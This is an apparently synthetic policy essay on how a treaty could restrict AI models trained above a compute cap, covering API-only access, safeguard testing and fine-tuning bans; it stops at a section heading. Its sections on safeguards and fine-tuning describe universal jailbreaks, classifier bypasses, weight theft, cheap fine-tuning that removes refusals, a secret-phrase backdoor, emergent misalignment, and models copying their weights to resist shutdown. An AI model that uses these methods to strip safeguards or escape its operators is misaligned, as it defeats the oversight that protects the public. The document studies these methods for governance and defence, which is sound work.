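# Custody, Escrow and Restricted Use of AI Models Trained Above a Compute Cap

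## Models trained above a compute cap and the choices short of deletion

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation anyone may use to train a new AI model. Several groups have drafted international agreements around such a cap. They reason that the most capable models have so far come from the largest training runs, and that large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. No state has adopted a cap. Any state that did would immediately face the problem of existing models, because companies have already trained dozens with more computation than the stricter proposals allow.

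Models trained above the cap are files, some stored on the servers of a few companies and others on private disks all over the world. Governments could leave them in full commercial use or order their deletion. A restricted-use regime is a middle option that keeps the model but limits who holds it, who uses it, for what, or how much of it runs.

### Weights, training and access

Training a modern AI model, which is a neural network, produces a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive.

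Training sets a model's weights. The developer shows the network a piece of text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference comes afterwards, when the trained model produces answers and its weights no longer change. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it then runs on a single cluster of a few chips.

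Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It is usually brief, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who holds the weights can use it to remove the refusals. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training, which covers all training after the first large run. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

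Most people use the leading models through an API (application programming interface), where their software sends requests to the provider's servers and gets answers back while the weights stay with the provider. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A model can go from API-only to open-weight overnight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its new model through an API in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It published them on that day, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that users could now download, modify and fine-tune the model and run it on their own machines. Moonshot cannot recall those downloads, although it can still switch off its API.

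### Estimating training compute

If a developer discloses two numbers, anyone can estimate a language model's training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as explained in *Estimation* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

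"Active" matters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, is a good case to work through. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, for the later V3.2, which The Decoder, a news site, describes as still built on the V3 design. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. So

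C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Someone who plugged in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much.

If a developer keeps the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) secret, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50 percent. If they lack those figures too, they can estimate it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 31.

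Errors of that size would matter a great deal to a developer near the cap. DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro gives 49 billion active parameters, and the technical blog post *The Big Picture* gives 33 trillion training tokens. The formula then yields 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 percent below a cap of 10^25, before counting any post-training. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters according to *Kimi K3*, a digest of Moonshot's technical report, and would cross 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens. That is about half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so K3 is very probably over the cap. A treaty body would need the training records to settle such cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, so regulators have had little practice in checking them.

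### Where the proposals put the line

The compute thresholds already in law trigger duties rather than cap training, so a developer who accepts the duties may train above them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP has become a common trigger for additional scrutiny.

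Actual prohibitions appear only in proposals, and their caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares that draft with three others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both set it at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25 upward.

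| Cap on new training (FLOP) | Proposed by | Publicly known models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 50 to 100 by mid-2025, among them DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 33 by mid-2025, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |
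| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | None; the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |

These counts are too low. The 33 models above 10^25 come from a list by Epoch AI, which also names 22 that might exceed that threshold and doesn't count fine-tuned versions of the same base model separately. The counts are also more than a year old, and developers have kept training models since. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 would grow from one in February 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027.

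The row at 10^27 may well be empty only because reliable public figures for the newest closed models are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a run twice the size of Grok 4's would be expected within about five months of it. Hardware is no obstacle, at least at the lower caps. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the data center could complete that many each month, which is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP about every 17 hours.

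Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit compute instead. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, while Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Setting the cap at 10^24, below models already in daily use, leaves a margin for later, more efficient training.

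The drawback of this margin is that the line does not sort existing models by danger. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The strictest draft would put both DeepSeek-V3 and the strongest models of 2026 over the cap, so the FLOP count alone cannot justify restricting any one of them.

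### Why existing models may keep running

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the most detailed of these agreements. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either country can veto the coalition's technical body. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, and inspectors from both countries must give written approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements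 check what the chips are doing. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. It provides for sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, force.

The AI draft cites two precedents for setting a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and under the START treaty of 1991 each side phased out more than four thousand warheads. Unlike those treaties, the draft lets people keep using existing models that exceed the cap, though it bans new training above the cap and large post-training runs on old models.

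Its commentary gives several reasons for allowing continued use of existing models. Developers have openly released the weights of many over-cap models, so preventing their use is not feasible. Inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model far more easily than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. Continued use also preserves the benefits of AI and gives states a motive to join, since only members may operate large clusters. Finally, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer.

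The last reason matters most, because infeasibility excuses only open-weight models, and a single company could switch off a closed one. Barnett, from the same institute, states explicitly that existing models may run because they are not "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly, to include any model that can cause catastrophic harm directly, that can substantially help to develop a system that does, or that someone could modify into either. Once such a model exists, the regime must cover inference as well as training and monitor even small clusters, which Barnett suspects may be prohibitively difficult. He advises never training such a model, but this doesn't address what to do with one that a company has already trained.

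Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warned that substantial danger would probably come from post-training or inference on models already trained. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. Whether or not Mythos meets Barnett's definition, its developer concluded that an existing model was unsafe to sell in the ordinary way, which makes it hard to defend a blanket exemption based on the models of August 2025. A treaty negotiated now would have to judge existing models one by one and specify what happens to those that fail.

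### Four questions about any restriction

Restricted-use proposals are easiest to compare by who holds the weights, who may use the model, what they may do with it, and how much of it may run.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | What they may do | How much may run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only access | The provider | Customers the provider accepts | Whatever the provider's safeguards let through | No limit |
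| Ban on fine-tuning | No change | No change | Run the model without retraining it | No change |
| Ban on distillation | No change | No change | Use the outputs, except to train another model | No change |
| Research-only access | The provider or approved laboratories | Approved researchers | The stated purpose | No change |
| Limit on inference | No change | No change | No change | A fixed amount of computing |
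| Sealed escrow | A custodian | Nobody, until stated conditions are met | Nothing before then | None before then |

Real arrangements combine the rows. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and gave a limited set of partners access only for a defensive cybersecurity programme, which settles the first three questions. The same model can also be offered under two sets of restrictions. Anthropic later published a single system card, its safety assessment, for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version it sells to the general public with added safeguards.

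Of the four questions, who holds the weights matters most. Once the weights are public, anyone can use the model, and rules about purpose or quantity bind only people who choose to obey them, unless the forbidden use needs so many chips that inspectors would notice. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so most of the restrictions in the table can no longer be enforced on it.

### Misuse, theft and loss of control

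A restriction is worth its cost only if it lowers some particular risk, and three different risks are at stake.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by carrying out a large cyberattack or developing a new biological weapon. This requires a user to make a request, so a provider can try to block it by vetting users or screening their requests.

Theft of weights means copying the file without permission. The thief may be a hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee. Barnett adds the developer itself, which might want to slip a copy out of secured hardware and would find this much easier than an outsider would. Theft does no immediate harm, but it defeats the regime because the thief can then decide who uses the weights, for what, and how much. Nobody can be confident of having undone a theft, since no known method proves that every copy is gone. Preventing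 theft depends on keeping few copies and limiting how many people can reach them. A strict list of approved customers doesn't protect a file on a poorly guarded server.

Loss of control is harm caused by a model that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop or correct. It is the main concern of Scher and colleagues, and it can happen without a malicious user or a thief. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He also describes a less dramatic route, in which a model that is not dangerous in itself speeds up AI research until its developer has a dangerous successor. This second route can take place entirely inside the company that lawfully holds the weights, with its own staff as the only users.

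## API-only access

API-only access keeps a model's weights on servers that the provider controls. This includes access through chat apps, which only pass messages to those servers. Companies already sell most of the leading closed models this way, so a treaty that required it for over-cap models would change little at first. But the treaty would stop a company from publishing the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and governments could require specific safeguards as a condition of keeping a model online.

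Arrangements that look the same to the customer can differ in who holds the weights. A developer can license its weights to a cloud company that serves the model from its own data centers, so both companies must guard the weights and apply the rules. Even a cloud company that only rents out the machines adds a step between the developer and the customer. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own platform. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the model's return from a suspension, gave a date for Anthropic's platform but none for the clouds. A treaty would have to specify which companies may hold copies of the weights.

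A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff. This prevents misuse by outside customers, but rules about customers don't apply to staff.

The general idea goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers had mostly argued about which code and models to publish. Shevlane pointed out that software is also a tool that people can use without having a copy, as OpenAI's customers had done with GPT-3 since 2020. For this to work, the developer must restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services do both better than software on the user's own machine.

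### What the provider keeps by holding the weights

The provider can first screen each request before the model answers and each output before the user sees it. This mainly reduces misuse, but it may also reduce the risk of loss of control, because a filter can stop a hacking attempt whether the user or the model started it. OpenAI says its protections for GPT-6 Astra cover harmful cyber actions started by either. Anthropic also screens Fable 5's traffic for work on frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines, because it is concerned that the model could speed up rivals with weaker safeguards. This screening guards against a dangerous successor only when the builder is a customer, and Anthropic's own staff used the model extensively before its release.

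Logs help detect attacks that no single request reveals. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. Logs can also reveal a model misbehaving, though the provider sees only part of what happens at the customer's end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates monitoring as a weak protection when governments use its models, because the company can observe outside deployments far less well than its own. It also lists two ways a misaligned model could do harm that became relevant only with general release, both of them through the API: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

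Suspending an account lowers misuse, as long as the provider recognises a banned customer who comes back under another name. Providers can also take milder measures. OpenAI, for example, treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively.

A provider can also reduce misuse by updating its safeguards after someone finds a flaw in them. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because users run their own copies and can switch off any filters around them, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

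Withdrawing a model from all users is the bluntest control. Three days after the June launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to cut off every user's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and most users did not regain access to Fable 5 until July. Withdrawal ends misuse through the API. It also protects against loss of control better than the other controls do, provided the model is running only where the provider thinks it is.

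None of these controls protects the file itself. A model with customers worldwide has to run on many networked machines, which are harder to guard than a file in storage.

### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and was released only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

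Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. In the chat apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the same fallback.

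The classifiers cover cybersecurity, frontier AI development, distillation attempts, and most of biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved any fallback.

Test results show how much depends on the classifiers. Anthropic had its models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Fable 5 customers use the same weights as Mythos 5, but with the classifiers in place they should get roughly Opus 4.8's results. On ExploitBench, a similar test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work by then.

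Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems to find weaknesses. It also blocks much low-risk dual use, and aims to allow benign work such as debugging. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request and differ only in identity and authorisation. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests for all Fable 5 users until it can better restrict them to people it knows to be legitimate.

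The paired design lets a provider or a regulator grant permissions by person and by subject. Anthropic's plans at launch included a programme for biologists that would turn off the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards on. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocks advanced functions such as exploit creation for now and plans to open more complex workflows to trusted users.

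The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

### How well the safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests of a given type, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

AISI tests models for leading companies. Its *Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, states that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tried, though finding them had come to take more effort. The time an expert needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. Protections improved much more slowly in other subjects and at some other companies.

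Tests of jailbreak defences in 2026 have had mixed results. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic's defences had survived 1,700 hours of attack by January without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that AISI later needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request AISI tried. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

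Fable 5 did better, although the evidence at launch was limited. Anthropic's launch page cites more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak, but those hours come from a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and broke the safeguards on two individual tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants in both competitions had no API access, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks.

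Anthropic's own automated attacker was more capable because it could rewind and try again when blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

AISI also tried to jailbreak Fable 5 before launch. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and the methods were new.

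AISI's testers sometimes have advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. But a determined government or criminal group can keep attacking for months. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts and planned to patch any weaknesses found afterwards.

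More recent tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that an outside team sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

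A regulator would still have to determine which failures matter, and nobody has agreed on a scale. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The Amazon report that preceded the June order caused a bigger dispute. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws, and classed the bypass as minor. It has since drafted a five-level severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. A treaty body could use something like this to set in advance which failures require a patch and which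 require a shutdown, though it would be odd to let the providers write the scale alone.

On this evidence, good safeguards make misuse slow and difficult but don't rule it out. AISI argues that they give defenders time to prepare before others have the same capability without safeguards, which will eventually happen as training gets cheaper. A cap on training compute would slow that process and so should give defenders more time.

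### Whether API-only access could last

API-only access could be a lasting middle tier between free release and deletion if the weights stayed secret, providers could identify their users, and providers had reason to follow the rule.

One old worry about secrecy was that customers might reconstruct a model from its answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this was partly possible. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, an attacker can use the scores from many queries to work out h and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. The team recovered this layer, but no others, from two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Customers can still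 distill a model, which copies some of its abilities but not its weights.

Ordinary theft is the more serious objection. Anthropic concedes that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It replies that such states don't currently seem to be prioritising this and that it is working on better protection. That reply is weaker under a compute cap, because existing models of that size become scarce and a state that can't build its own has more reason to steal one. API-only access probably keeps weights from most criminals, but how long it would keep them from a major intelligence service depends on physical and computer security, which the access rule doesn't improve.

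In the only large test of identity checks, the June order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone. Any rule based on who the customer is, whether by country, profession or criminal record, would run into the same problem on a service open to the public.

A provider doesn't have to identify every user. It can give unknown users the restricted version and check only those who want more. Anthropic now does this for Mythos 5.1. It has a verification programme for life scientists and, at the September launch, planned to extend another to cybersecurity workers. A provider can feasibly vet a limited number of laboratories and security firms, but not the whole public. This approach seems right for rules about dangerous subjects, but it doesn't help with a rule that excludes whole countries.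 It also leaves classifiers as the main protection against everyone the provider hasn't checked.

The provider's incentives matter because it also sets the classifiers. It earns money from use, and every harmless request it blocks annoys a paying customer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. Within two days of the launch, it had changed how the safeguards on frontier AI development worked. In September it began to let all Fable 5.1 customers search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking such searches in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. These changes may all have been sensible, but in a treaty the substance of the rule would be which requests are blocked, and a company that profits from use would be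 changing it.

In Anthropic's favor, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch and deliberately blocked more than it needed to. Excessive blocking also disrupts customers less when a weaker model answers instead. A provider that has lost its best product for nearly three weeks over a bypass it considered minor also has a strong motive to avoid another.

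But these facts are about one company. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into it. If a treaty required only that over-cap models stay behind an API, a provider with hardly any safeguards would comply as fully as the most careful one, and people intending misuse would go to that provider. The treaty would have to set a minimum standard for safeguards and require testing against it. Outside testers can do much of this testing without holding the weights, as AISI and its US counterpart already do by agreement with the companies. AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests they would also need notice of every change and the right to test the version in service.

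## Bans on fine-tuning

Outsiders can change a model's weights even when the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading their own examples. OpenAI then ran the altered copy for that customer.

A ban on fine-tuning could preserve an over-cap model's safety training and stop people from training an old model into a much stronger one. These aims need different rules, because weakening a model's safety training takes far less compute than making the model much more capable.

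### Why later training weakens safety training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, when it has already picked up most of its knowledge. The refusals cover that knowledge without erasing it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights again for a different purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write that purpose as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

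−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

For each example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. Minimising the sum makes the wanted answers more probable. If the customer's examples include no dangerous requests, the formula does not reward the model for refusing such requests, so fine-tuning can change the weights that produce refusals.

Qi and colleagues measured this drift in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5. One pass through Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent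 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama. Deliberate training on 100 harmful examples raised it much further, to 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80 percent for Llama. Ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8 percent.

These models are old, and the accidental effect may be smaller in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51 percent in models that use all their parameters for every token.

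Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety training so easily, and more than one may be right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three from earlier work: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, it depends on a small share of the parameters, and models slip back toward their pretraining because that involved so much more data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that fine-tuning for an unrelated task can damage safety even if the first steps change the weights only in directions that don't matter for it. The curvature of the function that training minimises can then bend the path toward directions that do. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does sixteen times the damage. If this is right, a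 provider that checks only the first few steps of a run will miss most of the damage.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

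Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got the same effect from incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. They also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers.

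They traced the behaviour to a few features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity. Strengthening the most important one, which corresponds to a "toxic persona", made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned copies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned the persona in pretraining, and bad fine-tuning data only brings it out. That would explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to misalign a model.

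It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models showed it consistently. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters, which is worrying because over-cap models tend to be large. However, gpt-oss-120B, which has 120 billion parameters and is also over the strictest proposed cap, did not show the effect. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its behaviour elsewhere got worse, so stopping there would have avoided the misalignment.

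There are other reasons to discount the most alarming figures. The original study reported a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on the 48 questions fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues found little broad misalignment when they trained on human-written text, unless the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data.

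The loss of refusals is therefore the better-established danger and probably the more common one. But testing for refusals alone wouldn't be enough for a regulator. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

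### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A ban would be less necessary if developers could build safeguards that survived retraining, but most attempts so far have failed under serious testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and searched for the settings that made each model most harmful while leaving its general abilities largely intact. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 in the worst case. The models in this main test had at most 8 billion parameters, so none was close to an over-cap model, but the results give no reason to expect the defences to hold in one.

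A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons from the data for some of them. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the documents. In one version of the method, a small classifier then reviewed these and cleared the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute and caused no visible decline in performance on other subjects.

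The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering still held up after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid the best of the older defences, didn't bring the knowledge back either.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the method's limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for instance through a search tool, and none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The attack was also small in absolute terms, taking about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula and about 17 hours on two chips. They suspect that good training data would be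 a bigger obstacle for an attacker than compute, since their test material and its questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering comes too late for models that already exist, because the developer would have to repeat the pretraining on filtered data. For an over-cap model, the cap would forbid that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in this field and describes it as nascent. Treaty drafters should assume that anyone who can fine-tune an existing open-weight model can remove its refusals.

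### Three possible rules

The strictest rule would forbid fine-tuning by anyone, including the developer. A company that serves a closed model could comply, and inspectors with access to its servers could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with an earlier one. The ban would prevent fine-tuning from eroding safeguards by accident and keep customers from removing them. It would have almost no effect on an open-weight model, because nobody could see the violation. Fine-tuning can take much less hardware than a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses cooling equipment like that found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

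A milder rule would allow fine-tuning only through the provider, with checks before, during and after training. Qi and colleagues tried each kind of check on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all of them when asked to judge, but it missed another dataset that contained no openly harmful text and made the model nearly as harmful. Mixing 100 safety examples into the harmful data cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23 percent, still far above the 1.8 percent measured before fine-tuning. Tests after training could also miss harmful behavior. One altered model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of the test instructions, but to 63.3 percent when a secret phrase was added.

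Providers have probably improved since 2023, and they also control the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training GPT-4o at a much lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step, removed about three quarters of the emergent misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding performance. A provider can also keep running its classifiers on a customer's altered copy, so that the model's refusals, if weakened, aren't the only safeguard. Provider-only fine-tuning therefore seems defensible for closed models if the treaty also sets standards for the checks, but it can't work for models whose weights are already public.

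The remaining option is to limit how much compute anyone may use to train an existing model further. Of the three rules, only this one has much chance of applying to open-weight models.

### The ceiling of 10^23 FLOP

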